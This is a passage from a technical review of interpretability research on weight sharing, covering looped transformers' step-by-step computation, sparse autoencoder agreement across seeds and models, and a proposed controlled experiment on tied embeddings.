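| Looped, run 3 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Ordinary, run 1 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Ordinary, run 2 | 17 | 25 | 29 | 30 |
| Ordinary, run 3 | 25 | 28 | 32 | 31 |
| Ordinary with extra losses, run 1 | 16 | 17 | 20 | 28 |
| Ordinary with extra losses, run 2 | 10 | 17 | 22 | 24 |

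The first six rows all use a learning rate of 0.0003. In the looped model, the nodes become readable one after another, a few layers apart. In the first ordinary run, no node is readable in the first 25 layers, and then all four become readable between layers 26 and 30. The other two ordinary runs are similar, except that one node becomes readable early, at layer 17.

The probes read only one position, so the ordinary model could be preparing the answer at other positions during the 25 layers before the burst. For instance, it could be joining links into longer ones at the positions where the prompt lists them.

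The last two rows show that a staircase can also appear without weight sharing. These models have 32 separate layers, but their training loss also covers predictions decoded after layers 8, 16 and 24. The extra losses train the model to predict only the final answer, yet the intermediate nodes still become readable gradually, at uneven intervals. Perhaps weight sharing and the extra losses both train the early layers to work on the task. The extra losses do this directly, while in a looped model the layers that run first also produce the answer. Sesodia and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

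One test ran the looped model on two prompts with the same cycle but different starting nodes, and copied the state around the answer position from one run to the other, to check whether the model uses the nodes that the probes can read. In three of five trained models, copying the state after loop 2 produced the other prompt's answer at least 97% of the time. This shows that the state there determines the answer, but not that the model uses those nodes, because the result would be the same if the copied state contained only the starting node or already contained the answer.

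A more demanding test used two different cycles with the same starting node. If the copied state holds the current node, the model should continue from that node along the cycle in its own prompt. Only one of the five models did this more often than chance, and it did so at most 19% of the time. It is therefore uncertain whether each loop continues from the node the previous loop reached.

The logit lens followed the path in even fewer models than the probes did, which may partly explain why lenses found so little step-by-step calculation in Huginn.

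### The loop budget affects the pace

Sesodia and colleagues also compared three looped configurations, each executing 32 layers in total, on eight-step paths. Two of the three models trained with two layers looped 16 times advanced about one node per loop and finished by loop 12. Models with four layers looped eight times needed about two loops for the first node and later covered two nodes in one loop. Models with eight layers looped four times covered several nodes in a single loop.

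The blocks in this comparison also differ in size, and a larger block can do more in one loop. Zhang and colleagues kept a two-layer block and changed only the number of loops. Their models had to give the combined permutation up to each position in the list, and they solved the positions in order:

| Loops in training, for a list of n items | Positions solved per loop |
|---|---|
| 2n | 0.51 |
| n | 1.00 |
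| n/2 | 2.00 |
| n/4 | 4.00 |

Each model's pace was almost exactly the slowest its loop budget allowed. On a related task, models that had learned to solve one position per loop switched to solving two per loop when training continued with fewer loops, in all four attempts.

The budget doesn't determine every model's pace, however. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Jiaju Wu, Yi Hu and Muhan Zhang trained 12 models on eight-step paths. Each model looped a two-layer block eight times and was trained with a loss only on the final answer. Five advanced one node per loop, two advanced two nodes per loop and then stayed at the answer, and the other five were irregular. The pace could also change within a model. In one that ran six loops, the prediction moved two nodes in each of loops 2 and 3, then one node in each of loops 4 to 6.

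### Selecting a move through the entering state

Decoded predictions show where a model has arrived but not what controls the next move. Wu and colleagues took the six-loop model with the changing pace, froze its weights, and inserted a trained linear map J before one additional loop:

h_7 = F(J(h_6)), with J(h) = h(D + AB) + b

D is a diagonal matrix, AB is a matrix of rank 48, and b is an offset. J changes each token's vector separately, so the frozen block F has to look up links elsewhere in the prompt. One map was trained to make the model move one node past its answer, and another to make it move two. On new graphs, the one-node map produced the intended move in 99.6% of cases and the two-node map in 98.2%. Without a map, the additional loop moved one node in 48.2% of cases.

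A trained map might create a new ability instead of selecting an existing one. To test this, Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of eight-loop models from the same starting weights. One model in each pair had a loss only on the final answer, and the other also had a loss for the correct node after every loop.

| | Loss on final answer only | Loss after every loop |
|---|---|---|
| No map | stays at the answer | moves one node |
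| Map for one node | 66.5% | 100% |
| Map for two nodes | 50.5% | 13.2% |

If the maps could create any move, the earlier training should matter much less. Results for other six-loop models also suggest that the maps select existing moves. In three models that normally advanced two nodes per loop, applying the two-node map twice reached the correct node in 85% to 98% of cases, compared with 18% to 23% for applying the one-node map twice.

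Much of the effect passes through attention. A head's attention pattern determines how much it reads from each position, and its values determine what it reads. Wu and colleagues ran the frozen block once with each map and moved only the second layer's attention patterns from one run to the other. Inserting two-node patterns into the one-node run raised the share of two-node answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. The reverse swap raised the share of one-node answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. These are averages over three models, chosen because they showed both kinds of move, so the effect may be weaker in others.

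They also tested Ouro 2.6B on a puzzle about people passing a letter. They fine-tuned the model on puzzles with up to four passes, froze it, and trained a map on puzzles with up to eight. On 256 questions with eight passes, the model answered none correctly without the map and 251 with it. When they copied the attention patterns of 16 heads in loop 4 from the run with the map into the run without it, the model answered 248 correctly. It answered none correctly when they copied only the values, or patterns from loop 2.

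The patterns in loop 4 therefore carry nearly all of the map's effect, but this doesn't show that they carry the choice of an operation. By the last loop, the run with the map may already have computed which sentence contains the answer, and the patterns may only point to it.

### How the state keeps track of progress

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) studied a looped model that follows a list of relations from a starting entity. For example, it might start with a person and find their employer, then the employer's city, then the city's country. The model was trained on lists of at most 11 relations. In each loop, it receives the prompt again, keeps the current entity at the last position, and attends to the next relation in the list.

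Replacing the state at the last position with the state from another example made the block apply the original example's next relation to the other example's entity. This happened in 100% of cases at step 5 and 95.2% at step 14, which is beyond the training range. A similar test mostly failed in the node-following models, but it succeeds here, so the current result is the input to the next step.

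Each relation's state also indicates whether the model has already used that relation. When Liang and colleagues gave the previous relation the state it had one loop earlier, the block applied it a second time in all 58 test cases. When they gave the current relation its state from a later loop, the block skipped it in all 58. The states of used and unused relations differ mostly along one direction. At step 14, putting a relation into its used state lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 9.4%. Adding that direction restored accuracy to 93.8%, while adding a random direction of the same length had no effect.

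Their other looped model, which receives the prompt only once and trains with a varying number of loops, instead stores successive entities at the positions of successive relations. The two models also differ in several other ways, including normalization, so no single design choice explains the contrast. In the model that receives the prompt once, an entity can remain readable after it stops being useful. After further loops, the output layer could still decode the second entity on the path in 96.9% of cases. But when the researchers copied that state to a later position, the model's score for the correct next entity was only 0.04, compared with 0.65 for a freshly computed state. Adding a single direction raised the score from 0.04 to 0.70.

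An explicit signal can also separate roles. In *One Model, Two Roles*, Shen, Su and Kyrillidis (2026) used one transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes by updating two states in turn. When only one kind of update received the puzzle, one state always decoded to a complete solution and the other left some cells undecided. When both received it, this difference nearly disappeared. Adding a token that identified the update then raised Sudoku accuracy from 52% to 58%, about the same as when only one kind of update received the puzzle.

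### Why repetition breaks down

If each move needs a suitable state, small errors in the state should accumulate. When Wu and colleagues applied the one-node map in successive loops, its accuracy over the first four was 99.6%, 93.6%, 57.9% and 20.5%. After eight loops it was about 10%, which is chance for ten nodes. The two-node map's accuracy fell to 23.4% by the third loop. This is only partly because the maps were trained for a single use. In another set of models, Wu and colleagues trained maps for repeated use over 16 loops, and accuracy was 97.4% in loops 9 to 16 but 35.1% in loops 17 to 32.

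Liang and colleagues traced one such failure to the state. On inputs of 30 tokens, the model that receives the prompt in every loop got 5.5% of steps 12 to 19 right. Replacing the state at the last position with the one from a 20-token version of the same path raised accuracy to 83.6%. The weights were unchanged, so the block could still perform the step when it received a good state.

Training runs also differ in how far the repetition extends. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, trained looped models to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits, with one loop per digit. Some runs handled much longer numbers, while others failed soon after 20 digits. The standard deviation between runs was 12 percentage points, compared with less than 1 for ordinary transformers, which all did badly. Varying the number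 of loops during training reduced the spread. With a fixed schedule, a model can learn a computation that gives the right answer only if it stops at the expected loop.

Re-feeding the input may also help. In *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, Labovich (2026) proves that without re-feeding, a looped network's fixed points can't depend strongly on the input.

### What one loop shows about another

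Sharing does guarantee that whatever the block can do in one loop is available in every other loop. Kohli and colleagues give the example of finding the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", which requires two facts in sequence. They compared a four-layer block looped twice with an ordinary eight-layer model on an artificial version of this task. Some facts appeared in training only on their own, never in a two-step question. On questions that used these facts, the ordinary model could decode the intermediate entity but failed at the second step, probably because it had stored the facts only in its early layers. The looped model eventually succeeded because its second loop has access to the same stored facts as its first.

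An analyst who finds that a head follows one link in loop 2 may therefore infer that it would do the same in loop 5 if it received the same state. This doesn't show that the head did so in a particular run, but copying states between loops can test that directly. The repeated stages that Blayney and colleagues found in language models don't show it either. Their mixing score measures how widely a head spreads its attention, so a head can have the same score in every loop while reading different tokens each time.

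Knowing which loop a component matters in doesn't help with editing its weights, because an edit applies to every loop. Zhang and colleagues changed feedforward weights they had selected as important in certain loops. The damage was no greater in those loops than in the others.

Missing intermediate results are also hard to interpret. Liang and colleagues trained models to update a number by the rule

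s_k = (s_(k−1) x_k + 1) mod 50

If a later multiplier is 10, the result depends only on the current number's remainder after division by 5, so the model can discard the rest. Some of the models gave correct answers on longer inputs even though many of the exact intermediate numbers were hard to decode.

Similarity between late loops is the weakest evidence that every loop performs the same step. Once the state reaches a fixed point, skipping a loop changes nothing and every later loop has the same activations and derivatives, whatever happened earlier. Zhang and colleagues trained 64 models that were all perfect on the training lengths, but whose accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0% to 100%. Skipping a loop never changed a correct answer in any of the 50 models they could test this way, so the test couldn't distinguish models that were accurate on longer inputs from those that weren't.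 They instead recorded the first loop after which each decoded answer stopped changing, and how this depended on input length. To compare the steps of a computation, an analyst should look at the loops before that point.

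## Separating the effect of sharing from other differences between models

Two SAEs trained on the same model learn partly different features, and two models of the same design also differ from each other. Tying is a good explanation for a difference between a tied and an untied model only if that difference is larger than both of these.

### How much two SAEs of one model agree

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on identical activations and changed only the random starting weights. Two SAEs list their latents in unrelated orders, so the latents first have to be paired. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Suppose two latents from each SAE have these similarities:

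| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Both A1 and A2 are closest to B1, but only one can be paired with it. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives a total of 1.65, while the other pairing gives 1.00, so the algorithm chooses the first.

Paulo and Belrose ran the algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both runs chose the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on a feedforward block of Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia block, about 35% of the latents in each still had no match in any of the other eight.

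These percentages depend on the SAE, so they can't serve as a general baseline. Agreement fell when Paulo and Belrose added latents or let more of them be active, and rose with longer training. Agreement also depends on the type of SAE. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of latents reappeared in nearly every run when the SAEs used a penalty on activation sizes to enforce sparsity, compared with 52% for TopK SAEs with about as many active latents. The SAEs with the penalty explained less of the variance (83% against 89%).

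The amount of training data can change how much SAEs agree while barely changing reconstruction. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With one SAE design, the share of strictly matched features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction was close to the reference throughout. These figures may overstate how much the data determines, because the SAEs may have started from the same random weights. In two of the three matched pairs printed in the paper, the latent has the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless they shared those starting weights.

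Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the public Gemma Scope suite also began from the same random seed. Some of the agreement between Gemma Scope SAEs for different layers may therefore come from the shared seed.

### Massive activations make important latents look random

Massive activations, the few very large entries that draw many heads' attention to the first token, also distort comparisons between SAEs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that the first principal component accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models.

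An SAE can reconstruct one large component in infinitely many ways. Suppose the component is (10, 0). One latent along (1, 0) can reconstruct it with an activation of 10. Two latents along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) can do the same with activations of 6.25 each, because their second coordinates cancel. Pairs at other angles work equally well. A TopK SAE limits only the number of active latents, so nothing in its loss favours the single latent, and each training run can settle on a different set. A penalty on the sum of activations does favour the single latent, because its activation of 10 is less than the pair's total of 12.5.

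Removing one of the two latents leaves (5, −3.75), which is wrong in both coordinates, so the latent looks important. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero, then checked whether each of the top 50 had a match in another run, meaning a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. In the five worst-affected models, 5% to 11% of the top 50 had a match, compared with 47% to 63% of all latents.

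Delisle and Tan's result seems to contradict Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that reproducible latents matter more in GPT-2. But Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of stable and unstable latents, while Delisle and Tan's result concerns the very top of the ranking. Over all latents, Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility.

Their figures for five models show how easily this effect could pass for an effect of tying:

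| Model | Embeddings | Variance along first component | Top 50 shared, TopK | Top 50 shared, ReLU with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | tied | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-2B | tied | 78% | 80.5% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | tied | 97% | 5.5% | 100% |
| Pythia-1.4B | untied | 96% | 10% | 98.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | untied | 97% | 56% | 97% |

GPT-2 is tied and has the lowest figure in the table, so comparing only Gemma with Llama or Pythia is not enough to show that tying makes important features reproducible. Nearly all of the difference disappears in the last column, even though the models are the same.

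Reconstruction scores have the same problem. If w is the share of variance along the first component, and the SAE rebuilds that component almost perfectly, then

unexplained share outside the component ≈ unexplained share overall / (1 − w)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. Two models can therefore have similar overall scores but very different errors outside the first component, where most of the content is.

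Delisle and Tan's remedy is to subtract the first component before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. Agreement between seeds among the top 50 rose to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. Across the whole dictionary it stayed between 44% and 68%, so the ordinary disagreement remains.

### Models from one family

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared models that share a tokenizer, such as Pythia 70M with 160M and Gemma-2-2B with 9B. They paired latents that were active on the same tokens, then discarded pairs that responded to punctuation, had no top token in common, or reused a latent from another pair. Usually 10% to 30% of the pairs remained.

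For the remaining pairs, they compared the two sets of decoder directions with SVCCA. This method reduces each set to its main dimensions, finds the combinations of dimensions that correlate best between the sets, and averages those correlations. The score for the middle layers of the two Gemma models was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. *Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) repeated the Gemma comparison and found scores of up to 0.73.

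None of these comparisons can reveal an effect of tying, because the models in each pair are either both tied (Gemma) or both untied (Pythia and Llama 8B). SVCCA would also be a poor way to measure that effect, because it ignores most linear stretching of the space. In the toy models, separate weights allowed this stretching and tied weights prevented it. A second measure, which compares the distances between features and so is sensitive to stretching, reached only about 0.2 in both studies.

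Lan and colleagues' controls show how much SAE quality affects similarity scores. Two SAEs trained with different seeds on the same layer of Pythia 70M had an average SVCCA score of only 0.38, far below the score for two different Gemma models. A layer can't be less similar to itself than two different models are to each other, so the Pythia score was low because the SAEs, trained on only 100 million tokens, were poor. A baseline has to use the same kind of SAE as the comparison it is used to judge.

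### Transformers and state-space models

State-space models such as Mamba have no attention. They compress the preceding text into a state of fixed size and update it at every token. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M and included the baselines that most such studies lack. Both models use the same tokenizer, were trained on the Pile and have a width of 768, and every SAE had 24,576 latents. For each Pythia latent, Wang and colleagues found the latent in the other model whose activations correlated with it most strongly over a million tokens. The averages were:

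| Compared with Pythia | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| The same model, SAEs from another seed | 0.81 |
| Pythia trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Retraining the SAEs alone lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.81. Retraining the model lowers it by another 0.05, and replacing its architecture by only 0.02 more. The true effect of the new architecture may be somewhat larger, because Mamba has twice as many layers and so had twice as many candidate latents.

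This comparison also mixes tied and untied models. Wang and colleagues mention in a footnote that Pythia has 30 million more parameters because its unembedding is separate, so Mamba is tied. Unless the effects of tying and architecture happen to cancel, tying can't have changed this average much either. It could still have changed the geometry, since correlations between activations measure whether two models respond to the same things, not how a latent's direction relates to the token vectors. Many of the best matches were also latents for single tokens, which almost any language model would probably have.

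A later study of a similar pair of models, *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026), has no baseline. It reports that 99.98% of Mamba-130M's features align with a feature of Pythia-70M. It measures alignment with the Jaccard index, the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. Every best match scored between 0.23 and 0.41, and Nagaraj and colleagues chose to count scores above 0.35 as aligned after seeing this range.

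A Pythia latent active on every token would score 0.4 with any Mamba latent active on 40% of tokens, regardless of what either detects. The narrow range of scores is more consistent with this kind of generic overlap than with 12,285 genuine matches. Scores for random pairs of latents with the same activation frequencies would show which explanation is right, but Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they have no such null distribution. The dictionaries also differed in size (12,288 against 32,768 latents), and the tying differed too.

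*SharedSAE*, a method for language models with the same name as the image-generator design described earlier, trains one dictionary for four models of about a billion parameters and gives each model its own encoder and decoder. The paper doesn't discuss tying, but three of the four models are tied at this size, according to the survey of model repositories in the first section. The table compares the variance explained by each model's own SAE with the variance explained by the shared dictionary when the model uses it alone.

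| Model | Embeddings | Own SAE | Shared dictionary | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | tied | 0.807 | 0.794 | 98% |
| OLMo 2 | untied | 0.812 | 0.795 | 98% |
| Qwen3 | tied | 0.838 | 0.804 | 96% |
| Gemma 3 | tied | 0.868 | 0.821 | 95% |

OLMo 2, the only untied model of the four, fits the shared dictionary almost as well as the best-fitting model. If tying strongly affected which features a model has, OLMo 2 should fit worst. This is only a hint, because it rests on a single untied model. Training also rewarded agreement among the four models, and their separate decoders let each model store the shared features in its own geometry.

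### One filter, many positions

Convolutional networks for images are an older and clearer case of weight sharing. They apply the same small filter w at every position p of an image x:

y(p) = Σ_q w(q) x(p + q)

If the image shifts, a filter's responses shift by the same distance and otherwise stay the same, a property called equivariance. A filter that detects a curve in one corner therefore detects it everywhere, so the network doesn't have to learn a separate filter for each position.

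Rotation is different because a curve turned by 90 degrees needs a turned filter, which the formula doesn't provide. Networks learn the rotated copies separately. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues described many such families in InceptionV1, an image classifier, including curve detectors that respond to the same shape at different orientations. The connections between two families often rotate with them, so a researcher can study one member and infer much about the others.

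Suppose a layer has to detect one kind of curve at 784 positions and in eight orientations:

| Weights shared across | Filters to store | Responses computed |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 6,272 | 6,272 |
| positions | 8 | 6,272 |
| positions and orientations | 1 | 6,272 |

All three networks detect the same curves in the same places, but the number of curve features is 6,272, eight or one, depending on which copies the architecture merges.

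The way a researcher collects activations can also merge copies. An SAE trained on individual positions pooled together can use one curve latent for all of them, while an SAE trained on the whole grid as one long vector would need a curve latent for each position. Similarly, a latent that serves four loops of a looped model counts once in a dictionary trained on the pooled states, but up to four times across separate dictionaries for each loop.

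Tied embeddings could merge features in a similar way. "The current token is Barack" and "the next token is probably Barack" are different facts about a text. An untied model has a separate vector for each, while a tied model starts with one vector for both. An SAE might therefore use one latent for both facts in a tied model but two in an untied model. This may not happen, because the layers can move either fact to a new direction, as the first MLP of GPT-2 seems to do for the current token. But if it does, counting latents would make the tied model appear to have fewer features even though both models hold the same information.

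### A matched test of tied embeddings

The tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B come close to a matched pair, but with one run of each on different data, they can't show how much two runs of the same kind would differ. Small models would be cheap enough to train several times. With a vocabulary of 16,384 tokens, a width of 512 and eight layers, the token matrix has as many parameters as 1,024 extra units in every feedforward block. Leaving out minor parameters such as normalization gains, this allows an exact control for the parameters that tying saves:

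| Model | Feedforward width | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Tied | 2,048 | 33.6 million |
| Untied | 2,048 | 41.9 million |
| Tied and wider | 3,072 | 41.9 million |

The wider model also does more computation per token, so neither tied model is a perfect control on its own. If both differ from the untied model in the same way, neither the number of parameters nor the amount of computation can easily explain the difference.

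For each of six seeds, all three models would have the same starting weights and train on the text in the same order. The untied model's output matrix should start as a copy of its input matrix, so that the model is identical to the ordinary tied model until the first update. Because token vectors can stay close to their starting values for a long time, the output matrix should be initialized independently in a few extra runs.

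The learning rate needs tuning separately for each of the three models, on seeds that the main experiment doesn't use. In the chain-following task, a single learning rate made looped models look far better than ordinary ones, and a lower rate removed most of the gap. The models should be compared both at checkpoints with equal loss and after equal amounts of text, since a better-trained model might have different features for that reason alone.

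Every model gets three SAEs at an early, a middle and a late layer, all with the same design, width, sparsity and number of training tokens. The design must be the same because some constraints, such as aligned training, raise agreement between seeds on their own. Each SAE should have its own random initialization. One set of SAEs should use the full activations, and another should leave out the first principal component. Both sets of results should be reported because tying might affect massive activations, in which case removing them would hide part of its effect.

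The first measurement is Wang and colleagues' average best correlation, S, between latents of different models. With T for tied and U for untied, the gap is

G = (S_TT + S_UU) / 2 − S_TU

The averages should compare only models from different seeds, because a tied and an untied model from the same seed share their starting weights and would look too similar. If tying has no effect, the labels "tied" and "untied" can be swapped within each seed. Six seeds allow 32 distinct ways to assign the labels, so the real assignment would give the largest gap by chance about 3% of the time. For scale, the drop between Pythia and Mamba is 0.02.

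A gap near zero would mean that tied and untied models respond to much the same things. It would be convincing only if the method can detect a real difference, which the researchers could check by training a few models on a different mix of text. A zero gap would also leave open whether tying changes the geometry or the results of other tools, so the experiment needs further measurements:

| Measurement | Evidence for an effect of tying | Evidence against |
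|---|---|---|
| Top output tokens of early latents | They match the tokens that activate the latent in both tied models, but not in the untied one | They match equally often in all three |
| Latents active both when a token is present and when it is the likely next token | More common in both tied models | Equally common in all three |
| Angles between decoder directions of matched latents | More alike within a type than between types | Equally alike |
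| Tuned lens at early layers, trained until it stops improving | Larger divergence in both tied models for every seed | Differences change sign between seeds |

If the wider tied model gives results closer to the untied model's, the parameters saved by tying are a more likely cause of the difference than the sharing itself. Amplifying the early latents would also test what they do. If the top output tokens differ between tied and untied models but amplification has similar effects in both, tying has changed how the latents are interpreted from those tokens, but not their role in the model.

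A fourth kind of model could help explain a positive result. It would keep one token matrix but insert a learned d by d matrix A before the output, so that W_U = A W_E^T. This adds only 262,144 parameters, and the direct path no longer has to be symmetric. If the effect disappears, the symmetry probably caused it. If it remains, the more likely cause is that the input and output still use the same token vectors. The experiment would need repeating at a larger size, because the token matrix makes up a quarter of the small tied model and a much smaller share of most large ones.
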